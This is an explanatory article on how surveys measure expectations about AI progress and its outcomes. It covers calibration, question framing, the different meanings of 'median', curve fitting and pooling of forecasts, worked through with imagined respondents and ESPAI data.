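# Measuring expectations about AI and the future in surveys: calibration, optimism scales and median-outcome questions

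## What these surveys ask and the terms needed to read them

Surveys of expectations about artificial intelligence (AI) ask researchers, experienced forecasters or members of the public when AI will reach some level of ability, and what that will mean for humanity. The first surveys, in the early 1970s, questioned a few dozen computer scientists, while recent ones have questioned thousands. Newspapers and policy papers usually report the results as single figures, such as a 50% chance of human-level AI by some year or a 5% chance of human extinction. What such a figure means depends on how the organisers worded the question and combined the answers, and often on which of several quantities "the median" refers to.

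### Four questions for one respondent

Take an imagined machine-learning researcher, Ruth, who opens a questionnaire and finds this:

1. By what years would you give a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people?
2. Suppose such machines exist at some point. Divide 100% among five long-run results for humanity: extremely good, good, neutral, bad, extremely bad.
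3. What is the chance that, before 2100, AI causes humanity to die out or to lose control of its future for good?
4. Of all the things to which you would give an 80% chance, what percentage do you think actually happen?

Ruth answers the date question with 2032, 2045 and 2085. She puts 5% on an extremely good result, 35% on good, 40% on neutral, 15% on bad and 5% on extremely bad. She puts 3% on the loss of humanity's future. She answers the last question with 70% because she suspects she is a little too sure of herself.

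The date question is meant to measure only what a respondent believes will be technically possible. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the model for the first three questions here, has respondents consider feasibility, ignore adoption, and assume that science continues without major disruption. If Ruth fears a war that would halt research for decades, her answer of 2045 should not reflect that fear.

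Ruth's answer on good and bad results is conditional too. It assumes the machines exist, so it doesn't show when she expects them. It also mixes a forecast with a value judgement, because two people who foresee the same world, say one in which nobody needs a job, may rate it differently. A question that makes Ruth spread 100% over the list of outcomes is an *outcome-allocation question*. Some surveys instead use an *optimism scale*, from which she would pick a single answer. The *survival question* covers only the worst part of the range and adds a deadline, which is one reason her 3% can be consistent with her 5% for "extremely bad".

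The fourth question is how far Ruth trusts the kind of number she has just given. This is different from expertise, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) had their respondents rate from 0 to 9 in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Someone can know neural networks thoroughly and still be 90% sure of things that happen 60% of the time. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues caution in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that being experts in AI research does not make their respondents experts in forecasting it.

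### Probabilities, curves and calibration

A *subjective probability* is a person's degree of belief, given what they know, expressed as a number. When Ruth gives a 10% chance that the machines will arrive by 2032, she means that it would surprise her about as much as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Her 10% isn't a measured frequency, because nobody can rerun the century and count how often the machines arrive by then.

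Her three dates are points on a *cumulative probability curve*, which gives the chance that the event has happened by each year. The curve never falls, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. Subtraction shows that she puts 40% on the thirteen years between 2032 and 2045, 40% on the next forty years, and 10% on "later than 2085 or never".

Surveys can collect such points in two ways. In a *fixed-probabilities question*, like the one Ruth answered, respondents are given a probability and name the year. In a *fixed-years question*, they are given a year, such as 2045, and name the probability. Both should trace the same curve, but in practice they don't. This is a *framing effect*, a difference caused by how a question is asked rather than by what it is about.

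The years on Ruth's curve are its *quantiles*. The 10% quantile is 2032, the 50% quantile, or median, is 2045, and the 90% quantile is 2085. Quantiles can also describe how answers vary across a group of people, and one sentence can contain both kinds. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and suggests reporting a 20% chance that the automation of all tasks or occupations is feasible by 2048, with the middle half of experts between 1% and 60%. The 20% is a probability read off a combined curve. The 1% and 60% are quantiles of the experts' individual answers, so a quarter of the experts gave less than 1% and a quarter gave more than 60%.

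*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and what happens. Suppose Ruth has given 80% to fifty events. If forty of them happen, she is well calibrated at that level; if thirty do, she is overconfident. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, so a single answer about the year 2100 can't show it. A well-calibrated forecaster can still know little. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Ruth's fourth answer gave her *self-rated calibration*, which is her own opinion of the match and may be wrong.

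### Three things called "the median"

Two more imagined respondents, Karim and Olga, fill in the same questionnaire. Karim thinks the machines will come either very soon or only after long, difficult work. Olga expects a long wait. The table shows the chance each assigns to the machines arriving by four dates, and how each divides 100% among the possible outcomes.

| | Ruth | Karim | Olga |
|---|---|---|---|
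| Arrived by 2032 | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Arrived by 2045 | 50% | 60% | 1% |
| Arrived by 2060 | 70% | 72% | 8% |
| Arrived by 2100 | 96% | 88% | 50% |
| Extremely good | 5% | 45% | 10% |
| Good | 35% | 15% | 45% |
| Neutral | 40% | 5% | 20% |
| Bad | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 30% | 10% |

The *median date* of a single forecast is the year by which that forecast gives the event a 50% chance. This is 2045 for Ruth, 2032 for Karim and 2100 for Olga. Describing 2045 as "the year Ruth thinks it will happen" would be misleading, because she considers the event as likely to happen after 2045 as by then.

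The *median respondent* to a question is the person whose answer is in the middle when the answers are sorted. For median dates, that is Ruth. For the chance of an extremely bad result, the answers are 5%, 10% and 30%, so it is Olga. The headline "Median researcher expects human-beating machines by 2045 and sees a 10% risk of disaster" therefore describes nobody in the sample, since Ruth's date is 2045 but she gives a 5% risk, while Olga gives a 10% risk but her date is 2100. Similarly, in the 2023 survey, the median answers for the five results, as AI Impacts lists them, add up to 75% rather than 100%, because a different person can be in the middle for each result.

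The *median outcome* also describes one person's beliefs, but about how good the future will be. To find it, we add up the person's percentages, starting from the best result, until the sum passes 50%. Ruth's running total is 5, 40, then 80, so her median outcome is "neutral". Karim's and Olga's are both "good". The middle of the three median outcomes is therefore "good", and the headline "Researchers expect AI to turn out well" would be defensible. But it would depend partly on the answer from Karim, who gives a 30% chance to an extremely bad result.

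Dates can also be misread because organisers often average everyone's curves into one before finding the 50% point. The average of the three respondents' probabilities is 20% for 2032, 37% for 2045 and 50% for 2060. The median date of the pooled forecast is therefore 2060, fifteen years after the median respondent's date. It would also be wrong to report this as "half of researchers expect this by 2060", since two of the three think it more likely than not by then.

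Grace and colleagues produced the best-known figure in the field by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), their name for the milestone in Ruth's first question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls this "a median estimate" of a 50% probability by 2047, which most readers will mistake for the answer of the person in the middle. Adamczewski does use the middle of the curves instead of their average, but even he concedes that his phrase "the median expert thinks" is a big simplification, because no expert answered a question about the particular years he reports.

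Medians are still popular for good reason, since extreme answers affect them less than they affect means. If Olga had written 3000 instead of 2100, the median of the three dates would still be 2045, but the mean would jump to 2359. Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose any year up to 5000, and for the 50% date they got a median answer of 2040 and a mean of 2081. Nobody can answer much earlier than the present, so the extreme answers are all late and raise the mean.

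### The main surveys

The earliest poll Müller and Bostrom list is one of 67 British and American computer scientists, which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. It included a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs. About half called the risk "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Small polls at conferences followed from 2006, and one of 35 people in 2011 used the format Ruth saw, in which respondents give a year for each of a 10%, 50% and 90% chance.

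Müller and Bostrom reused that format in 2012–13 and added a question about five possible outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. They surveyed four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 replied. Response rates ranged from 10% for the Greek association to 65% for the general-intelligence group, whose conferences Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted.

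The *Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (ESPAI) is the longest series. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs it among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. For the 2023 round, the organisers widened the pool from two venues to six, and 15% of those they reached took part. Some respondents answer a question about HLMI and others one about *full automation of labor* (FAOL), which applies the same idea to every occupation instead of every task. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of a 2024 round. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by a separate team, covers 296 researchers surveyed in 2019 and includes a follow-up with people who had answered in 2016.

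The Forecasting Research Institute runs the other two relevant projects. Its 2022 *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (XPT) brought together subject experts and *superforecasters*, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, to estimate threats to humanity's survival. Its *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) began in June 2025 and sends out new questions every month. The panel includes more than 300 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, 60 superforecasters, and about 1,400 members of the public.

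### Why a number and not a word

Michie's respondents could answer "substantial", and nobody can now tell whether they meant 5% or 50%. The economist Charles Manski based the standard case for asking for percentages on problems like this. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) discusses a question from the American General Social Survey on whether respondents are very likely, fairly likely, not too likely or not at all likely to lose their job within a year. Experiments show that people differ widely in how they interpret such phrases, and the same person may use one phrase differently for different events. The answers are also coarse. Manski credits an earlier economist, F. Thomas Juster, with observing that a shopper who says "yes, I intend to buy" reveals only that the chance is high enough to make "yes" a better answer than "no". Ruth would answer "no" to a yes-or-no question about human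 extinction, and so would someone who put the chance at 45%.

Percentages have a fixed scale, so one person's 20% may be comparable with another's. They can also be checked for consistency. A respondent who gives an event a 30% chance of happening by 2040 and a 20% chance by 2050 has made an error, because the later period includes the earlier one. Where events repeat, percentages can be compared with how often the events happen, which makes calibration measurable. Juster found that stated purchase probabilities predicted purchases better than yes-or-no intentions did.

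Respondents were as willing to give percentages as to answer verbal questions on the same subjects, and they used the whole scale, mostly rounding to the nearest 5. When Manski began this work in the early 1990s, colleagues had told him that the public would refuse such questions or answer only 0, 50 and 100. Practising first helped. One survey, for example, explained the scale and then began by asking for the chance of rain tomorrow.

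A deeper objection is that people may have no such number in mind until somebody asks for it. On this view, Ruth made up her 3% on the spot, from a vague unease and a sense of what a reasonable answer looks like. Manski grants that this suspicion cannot be refuted, since nobody can observe her thinking directly. He tests instead whether answers are sensible and consistent with one another, and reports that they mostly are "when the questions concern well-defined events that are relevant to respondents' lives". Losing a job next year is such an event, but a machine that outdoes people at every task, some decades from now, fits that description much less well, so his evidence only partly supports asking for percentages in AI surveys. It shows that people will use the scale, but not whether they have a settled belief behind the answer. *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*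 (Manski, 2017) also discusses research that doubts whether people have well-defined probabilities and report them accurately.

ESPAI's own results give doubters some support. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents one of two forms of the date question, and the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away in one form and 34 in the other. If respondents had already had probability curves in mind, the two groups should have roughly agreed. In its FAQ, AI Impacts defends asking anyway because any decision to speed up or restrain a technology already rests on somebody's guess, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever decides. The FAQ also recommends treating the figures as rough estimates.

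Manski proposes letting people answer with a range of probabilities when a single one would be falsely precise. ESPAI asks for one number, but if it allowed ranges, Ruth might have written "somewhere between 1% and 10%" on the survival question.

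## Asking when something will happen

Before Ruth could answer "2045", someone had to decide which event to ask about, what she should assume about the years in between, and whether to ask her for a year or a probability. ESPAI offers good evidence on how much these decisions matter because it randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the question. In the 2023 round, two descriptions of what looks like the same event produced pooled median dates 69 years apart.

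### Defining the milestone

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines HLMI as achieved once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the 2023 round repeated this definition. Machines would not meet it if people were still better at even one task, such as calming a frightened child in a dentist's chair, or if a robot operated better than any surgeon but cost ten times as much. The instructions exclude any part of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, as it is for a juror. They don't specify whether machines must beat typical workers or the best ones, and a respondent who pictures the best surgeon in the country will probably name a later year.

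Earlier surveys used a less demanding definition. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains that the organisers tightened the definition partly because they worried that earlier respondents had pictured a fairly low level of performance. With the new wording, the median answer to the most comparable version of the question was 2057, compared with dates between 2035 and 2050 in earlier surveys. The stricter definition may explain some of the difference, but the surveys also reached different people in different years.

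The 2016 survey itself allows a cleaner comparison, because the same respondents gave forecasts for several occupations and then for all occupations together. The table shows the median answers. Half the respondents gave years and the other half gave percentages. The HLMI answers come from separate respondents.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
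| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| One of the last occupations to go, chosen by the respondent | 100 | 0% |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 90 | 0.01% |
| All tasks (HLMI) | 40 | 10% |

If a question uses a vague phrase such as "AI that can do people's jobs", a respondent could answer ten years or a hundred, depending on which job they have in mind.

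"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) also has no agreed threshold. Metaculus, an online platform that combines forecasts from its users, lists four conditions that a system must meet. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, reports that in February 2026 these forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The review criticises the definition as both too strict and too loose. The conditions include general robotic abilities, so a system that could do any office job would not count as AGI until it had those too. But none of them covers working independently for long periods or having new scientific ideas, so a system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The 2033 date might therefore be too late for an employer planning for the automation of office work, and too early for somebody interested in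 automated science.

A fixed definition doesn't guarantee similar answers either. The 33 superforecasters who considered the same four conditions in the XPT in 2022 gave a 25% chance by 2048, 19 years later than the Metaculus date. That difference must come from who answered and when. Some changes of wording seem to matter little. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* asked about "human-level" machine intelligence, where ESPAI had asked about "high-level" machine intelligence. Its pooled median date was 2060, compared with 2058 in the paper's analysis of the 2016 survey.

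### Saying what to assume

A machine may be able to do a job for years before anybody uses it. ESPAI asks only about feasibility. It counts a narrower task as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could build a system to do it within a year if it wanted to. This keeps guesses about regulation, trade unions and customers' tastes out of the answers, but it also makes them less useful for predicting when jobs will disappear. A survey about job losses should ask about adoption directly.

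Because the HLMI question also assumes that science continues "without major negative disruption", Ruth's 50% for 2045 is a conditional probability. Suppose she also sees a 20% chance of a war or collapse that would prevent the machines from arriving by then. Her unconditional chance is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and her unconditional median date is later than 2045. Newspapers that print the HLMI date as a plain forecast omit this condition. Respondents may also interpret the condition differently. A world war would clearly count as a major disruption to science, but a respondent who expects governments to ban large AI training runs has to guess whether a ban would count.

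### Why all occupations take longer than all tasks

ESPAI defines full automation of labor (FAOL) as the point when, for any occupation, machines "could be built to carry out the task better ..." than people. Grace and colleagues found a pooled median date of 2116 for FAOL, compared with 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. This is strange, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every job, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI.

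The exact wordings make the puzzle worse. Respondents estimate when the machines will *exist* for HLMI, but only when somebody *could build* them for FAOL, so FAOL should come earlier.

The HLMI question also assumes that science continues undisturbed, while the FAOL question does not, so respondents who expect wars or collapses would give later dates for FAOL. In the 2023 answers, which Adamczewski lists before any curve fitting, the median chance of the event within twenty years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If the two events are the same and the assumption explains the whole gap, then 30% multiplied by the chance of no disruption must come to 2% or less, which puts that chance below 7%. Researchers would have to be about 93% sure of a disaster for science by 2043. Few people can believe that, so the missing assumption can explain only a small part of the gap.

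80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may picture a world in which machines are better at everything but people keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood. The instructions for both questions rule this out, though people don't always follow instructions. Even if some respondents did picture such a world, that wouldn't explain the answers about AI researchers, since hardly anyone wants AI research done by a human for its own sake. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043. The median answers for AI being able to do every task, including all of an AI researcher's tasks, were higher, at 10% by 2033 and 30% by 2043.

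The earlier questions may explain that contradiction. Before respondents reached FAOL, they gave forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they named themselves as likely to be among the last to be automated. In 2016 the median forecast was 100 years for this last occupation and 90 years for all occupations. Respondents seem to have still been thinking of a hard case and more or less repeated their answer to it. In 2023 the largest group of occupations they named was computer and mathematical work, followed by the sciences, so many had just been thinking about work close to their own, whose difficulties they know in detail. Respondents to the HLMI question were not given particular jobs to consider and may not have thought of the hardest ones.

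This is the most plausible explanation, but ESPAI can't confirm it, because the occupation questions always came before FAOL and never before HLMI. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. A future round could settle much of the question by giving the occupation questions first to a random half of each group and adding the assumption about science to both milestones. If the hard cases explain the gap, HLMI dates should move towards 2116 when the occupations come first.

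Anyone quoting ESPAI must choose between two results or combine them. Adamczewski found that other writers had reported the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date. He recommends merging the two sets of answers, which by his method gives a 50% date of 2073. A merged figure prevents people from quoting whichever date suits them, but it hides the gap between the two dates, which is the survey's most important finding about its own question. Publishing both dates together therefore seems better.

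### Giving a year or giving a probability

ESPAI's second experiment varied the form of the answer. The group of 875 people who answered fixed-probabilities questions put HLMI 17 years away, while the group of 837 who answered fixed-years questions put it 34 years away. Each person answered in the same form throughout, and the headline date of 2047 combines the two groups.

The effect is just as clear in the median answers that Adamczewski lists:

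| Form of question | Prompt | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| | Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| | Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Fixed years | Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| | Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| | Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) typically answered 20. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years typically answered 30%, and the typical answer reached 50% only at 40 years. The table also shows a gap between HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) in both forms of the question, so the form can't be the cause of that gap.

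AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2016 for every occupation in the survey and for most of the narrower tasks, and had already seen it in trials with paid online workers. It also holds for a job as familiar as retail sales. In 2023 the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance that machines could replace salespeople by 2043 at 50%, while about 85% of those who gave years put the 50% date at 2043 or earlier.

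One possible cause is that the listed years act as anchors, pulling answers towards them. Respondents who see 10, 20 and 50 years may take these as the range in which sensible people expect the event, and so spread the probability over it. This would fit retail sales, where the list extends well beyond the dates that other respondents name on their own. It doesn't fit FAOL. Respondents who supplied years put the 50% date 70 years away, beyond the end of the list, so anchoring should make the event seem nearer to those who saw the list. But those who saw the list gave a 10% chance at 50 years, whereas a straight line between the other group's answers of 10% at 40 years and 50% at 70 gives about 23%. The list therefore went with later expectations here too. Anchoring may contribute, but there must be another cause.

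The fixed-probabilities form might instead push sceptics into naming a date. Respondents could write "never", which the organisers recorded as 100,000,000 years. The mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, so fewer than 1 in 100 respondents can have written "never". In the fixed-years form, at least 15% of respondents gave FAOL no chance within 50 years. Some of them may have expected it later, so the comparison is only suggestive.

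A habit of writing small numbers would also produce the observed pattern, because a small number of years means the event is near, while a small percentage means it is far off. This conjecture would be easy to test by asking some respondents for the chance that the event will *not* have happened by each year. If small numbers are the cause, these respondents' answers should imply earlier dates. Testing the effect of anchors would require giving people different lists of years, for instance 10, 20 and 50 for half and 25, 50 and 100 for the rest. ESPAI has never varied its list on purpose. The HLMI question stops at 40 years only because of a typing error in 2016, which the organisers kept so that later rounds would remain comparable.

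Surveys of the general public sometimes avoid percentages. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 Swedes whether AI would lead to machines able to do all types of jobs as well as humans. The 28.4% who said yes then picked one of six periods, from less than a year to more than 20 years. These questions are easy to answer, and they separate people who expect an event late from those who don't expect it at all. But a person who sees a 45% chance has to say no, and the analysis then counts that answer as "never". It is also impossible to tell whether "more than 20 years" means 2050 or 2300.

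### Experiments where the answer is known

Nobody can yet check whether 17 or 34 years is closer to the truth, but experimenters can compare similar question formats on questions that resolve soon. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recruited 1,147 people online to forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate on a given day. In the quantile format, which corresponds to fixed probabilities, participants gave the values they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. In the probability format, they divided 100% among five ranges of values. Everyone answered two sets of six questions at the start of the study and again at the end, with the formats swapped.

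The researchers scored quantile forecasts with the S-score. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) also uses this score but calls it pinball loss. If the event comes later than the year given for probability *q*, the penalty is *q* times the number of years between them. If it comes earlier, the penalty is 1 − *q* times that number. Suppose HLMI arrives in 2040. Ruth's 10% date of 2032 adds 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 points to her score, her 50% date of 2045 adds 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and her 90% date of 2085 adds 0.1 × 45 = 4.5, for a total of 7.8. Somebody who had answered 2038, 2041 and 2050 would have got 1.7, which is better because lower scores mean smaller penalties.

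The quantile format was much better at identifying skilled forecasters. People's accuracy at the start and end of the study had a correlation of 0.58 in the quantile format and 0.26 in the probability format. Accuracy in the three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in accuracy at the start and end for quantile forecasts, and 17% for probability forecasts. Simulations suggested two reasons why the probability format did worse. When an outcome falls in the expected range, nearly everyone scores well, so it is hard to tell who is skilled. When it falls in an extreme range, the best scores go to poor forecasters who bet heavily on something unlikely and got lucky.

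These results favour fixed probabilities for finding good forecasters, but they don't show that the forecasts were more accurate. Scores from two different rules can't be compared directly, and a person can be consistently wrong. *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments* describes a similar obstacle in research on stock forecasts, where each format has its own measure of miscalibration. The probability format in these experiments also differs from ESPAI's, because participants divided 100% among ranges instead of giving cumulative chances. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* also reports that errors and signs of confusion were more common in the quantile format, including sets of five values that didn't rise in order.

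Having people draw the whole distribution may reduce such errors. In an online experiment, 619 adults saw 100 numbers between 1 and 10 in quick succession, then predicted what a fresh draw of 100 from the same source would look like. Some placed 100 virtual balls in ten columns to make a picture of the draw. Others typed the values they expected at particular positions, such as the 11th or 50th number when all 100 were sorted by size. Values read off the pictures were exactly right 49% of the time, compared with 26% for typed values, and their average error was less than half as large. Ranges that should have covered 80% of the numbers covered about 82% when read off the pictures, but only 48% when typed. About 60% of the people who typed values gave at least one out of order, which is impossible with the balls.

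So people can know more about a distribution than the numbers they type show. But participants in that experiment had just seen the data, and researchers forecasting HLMI have seen nothing comparable. A drawing tool could help Ruth express her beliefs consistently, but it can't give her more evidence about when HLMI will arrive.

### A model question

The following question is for a 2027 survey about work people do on computers. A random half of respondents see the two blocks of dates and probabilities in reverse order.

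> *Remote work* means any job that a person can do entirely from a computer, such as bookkeeping, writing software or leading a scientific project. Remote work is *automatable* once AI systems exist that could do every such job without human help, at least as well as a typical person employed in it in 2027, and at no higher cost. A job counts even if employers prefer people for it or the law requires a person to do it. Assume that no war, disaster or legal ban stops AI research for more than a year. What is the chance that remote work will be automatable by the end of 2030, 2040, 2060 and 2100? Each answer should be at least as high as the one before. By the end of which year does the chance reach 10%, 50% and 90%? Write "never" for any level you think it will not reach. What is the chance that the assumption about war, disaster and bans will hold until the end of 2060?

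Limiting the milestone to remote work excludes robotics, whose inclusion 80,000 Hours identifies as a weakness of the Metaculus definition. "Every such job" is still a strict standard, so the examples include one that is hard to automate, the scientific project, to give all respondents the same hard case to start from. Including it probably makes their dates later, and a designer can measure this effect by leaving it out for some respondents. "A typical person employed in it in 2027" specifies which workers the machines must match and keeps the standard from rising as people get better tools. "Exist" and "could do" make clear that the systems must be real but that nobody has to be using them.

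The assumption mentions bans because respondents would otherwise have to guess whether "disruption" covers them. Readers can use answers to the last question to calculate a lower bound on the unconditional chance. If a respondent gives a 60% chance by 2060 under the assumption and an 80% chance that the assumption holds until then, the unconditional chance is at least 48%.

Calendar years prevent two problems that ESPAI has had. Some of its respondents typed a year such as 2033 into a box meant for a number of years, and "in 20 years" refers to a different date in every round. The question includes a reminder that the chances cannot fall for later dates because 206 of ESPAI's 2,752 respondents to date questions gave probabilities that fell. Some of them appear to have divided 100% among the three dates. The list of years runs to 2100 so that people who expect a long wait can say how long,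 and "never" is an explicit option because few people will write it unprompted.

Everyone answers in both forms because neither has proved more accurate for events this far away. Comparing people's answers to only the first block they saw repeats ESPAI's experiment and measures the framing effect. The survey software can then plot both sets of answers on one graph and flag contradictions. If Ruth has given a 40% chance by 2060 but named 2045 as the year when the chance reaches 50%, she can see the conflict and decide which answer to change. The organisers should keep her original answers and publish the medians from before and after the revision.

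## Turning individual answers into one forecast

The organisers of the 2023 ESPAI survey calculated its 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from the answers of 1,714 people, who each gave three numbers. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then pooled the curves. Adamczewski repeated both steps with other methods and found that the forecast hardly depends on the kind of curve, but its early and late dates change a good deal with the pooling method.

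### Fitting a curve to Ruth's answers

Analysts can't average the raw answers directly, because some respondents named years and others gave probabilities for fixed years, and those fixed years differ between the questions on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). Fitting a curve to each respondent's answers gives a probability for every year, so analysts can combine answers given in different forms.

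Suppose Ruth answered in 2025, so her dates of 2032, 2045 and 2085 were 7, 20 and 60 years away. Grace and colleagues fit a *gamma distribution*, a standard curve for waiting times that starts at zero and has a long right tail, to each set of answers like hers. The probability density at *t* years after the survey is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) × *e*^(−*t*/*θ*), where *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* its scale.

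A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, its scale and its shape, so it can match two of Ruth's answers but not, in general, all three. Changing the scale stretches the whole curve without changing the ratios between its dates, so the shape alone has to produce both of Ruth's ratios. Her 50% date is 2.9 times as far away as her 10% date, and her 90% date is 3 times as far away as her 50% date. A gamma curve with the right first ratio has a second ratio of only 2.2, which would put her 90% date 44 years away instead of 60. One with the right second ratio has a first ratio of 5.3, which would put her 10% date under four years away instead of seven.

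The fitting program therefore has to choose which answers to miss and by how much. It does so with a *loss function*, a formula that turns the misses into a single penalty, which the program makes as small as it can. If *p* is the probability that the respondent gave at some point and *f* is the probability on the fitted curve, two common choices are:

> Squared error = Σ (*p* − *f*)²
>
> Log loss = −Σ [*p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)]

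Σ is the sum over the three points, and ln is the natural logarithm. Grace and colleagues used squared error. The table shows the values of several gamma curves at Ruth's three dates.

| Curve | 7 years | 20 years | 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's own answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Gamma through her first two answers | 10% | 50% | 97% |
| Gamma through her last two answers | 19% | 50% | 90% |
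| Gamma with the least squared error | 13% | 47% | 93% |
| Gamma with the least log loss | 12% | 45% | 92% |

The two loss functions rank the curves in the second and third rows differently. The curve through Ruth's first two answers has the lower squared error, 0.005 against 0.008, because it misses by 7 percentage points rather than 9. The other curve has the lower log loss, 1.37 against 1.40, because log loss is sensitive to *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Moving Ruth from 90% to 97% more than triples her odds, from 9 to 1 to over 30 to 1, while moving her from 10% to 19% about doubles them.

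Fitting a curve with squared error can effectively disregard a respondent's 10% or 90% answer. If she says 90%, the curve can rise to 100% at that point with a penalty of only 0.01. Under log loss, the penalty grows without limit as the curve approaches 100%, because her answer leaves a 10% chance that the event won't have happened by then. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years and whose fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. In the badly fitted cases he examined, the worst miss was always at the 10% or 90% answer, never the 50% answer. He judges that squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data.

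The errors are smaller for Ruth. The squared-error curve reaches 10%, 50% and 90% in 2031, 2046 and 2077, so the fit moves her median date by one year and her 90% date by eight. Such errors have little effect on the pooled forecast for the whole survey, which barely moved when Adamczewski switched to log loss or to other families of curves. He suggests this is because most of the individual fits were acceptable, but says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

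He still prefers curves that pass through every answer, and uses his own proprietary family of them. A simpler option is a *piecewise uniform* distribution, which spreads probability evenly between the stated points. Ruth's curve would then rise in a straight line from 10% in 2032 to 50% in 2045, though the analyst would have to invent a final year for the last 10%. The *metalog* is smoother and can take extra parameters when there are more answers to match. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) evaluated these two on 6,864 expert estimates from 49 studies.

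LEAP's analysts measure the misses in the units of the answer rather than in probability. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they use least squares on the quantiles to fit a gamma curve to quantities with a limit on one side only, and a beta curve to quantities with limits on both sides, such as percentages. If they fitted Ruth's dates this way, a miss of eight years on her 90% date would count 64 times as much as a miss of one year on her median date, so the fit would stay closer to the late date at the expense of the others. LEAP usually asks for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, and the white paper warns that the curves may be less reliable outside that range. A "10% chance by 2032" read off such a curve would depend more on the gamma formula than on the panellist's answers.

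### Three ways to pool

An analyst can plot all the curves on one graph, with years along the bottom and probabilities up the side. They can then pool the curves vertically, by choosing a year and combining the probabilities for that year, or horizontally, by choosing a probability such as 50% and combining the years in which the curves reach it. Taking the mean horizontally doesn't work for these surveys. ESPAI records "never" as 100,000,000 years, so one such answer among 2,000 would add 50,000 years to the mean.

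The earlier example of Ruth, Karim and Olga can show how three vertical methods differ.

| Arrived by | Ruth | Karim | Olga | Mean of probabilities | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 2045 | 50% | 60% | 1% | 37% | 50% | 20% |
| 2060 | 70% | 72% | 8% | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| 2100 | 96% | 88% | 50% | 78% | 88% | 85% |

To get the *geometric mean of odds*, the analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds, takes the root (a cube root for three people) and converts the result back to a probability. For 2045 the odds are 1, 1.5 and 1/99. Their product is about 0.015, and its cube root is 0.247, which is a probability of 20%. The same answers therefore give a pooled median date of 2045 using the median, 2060 using the mean, and some time after 2060 using the geometric mean of odds.

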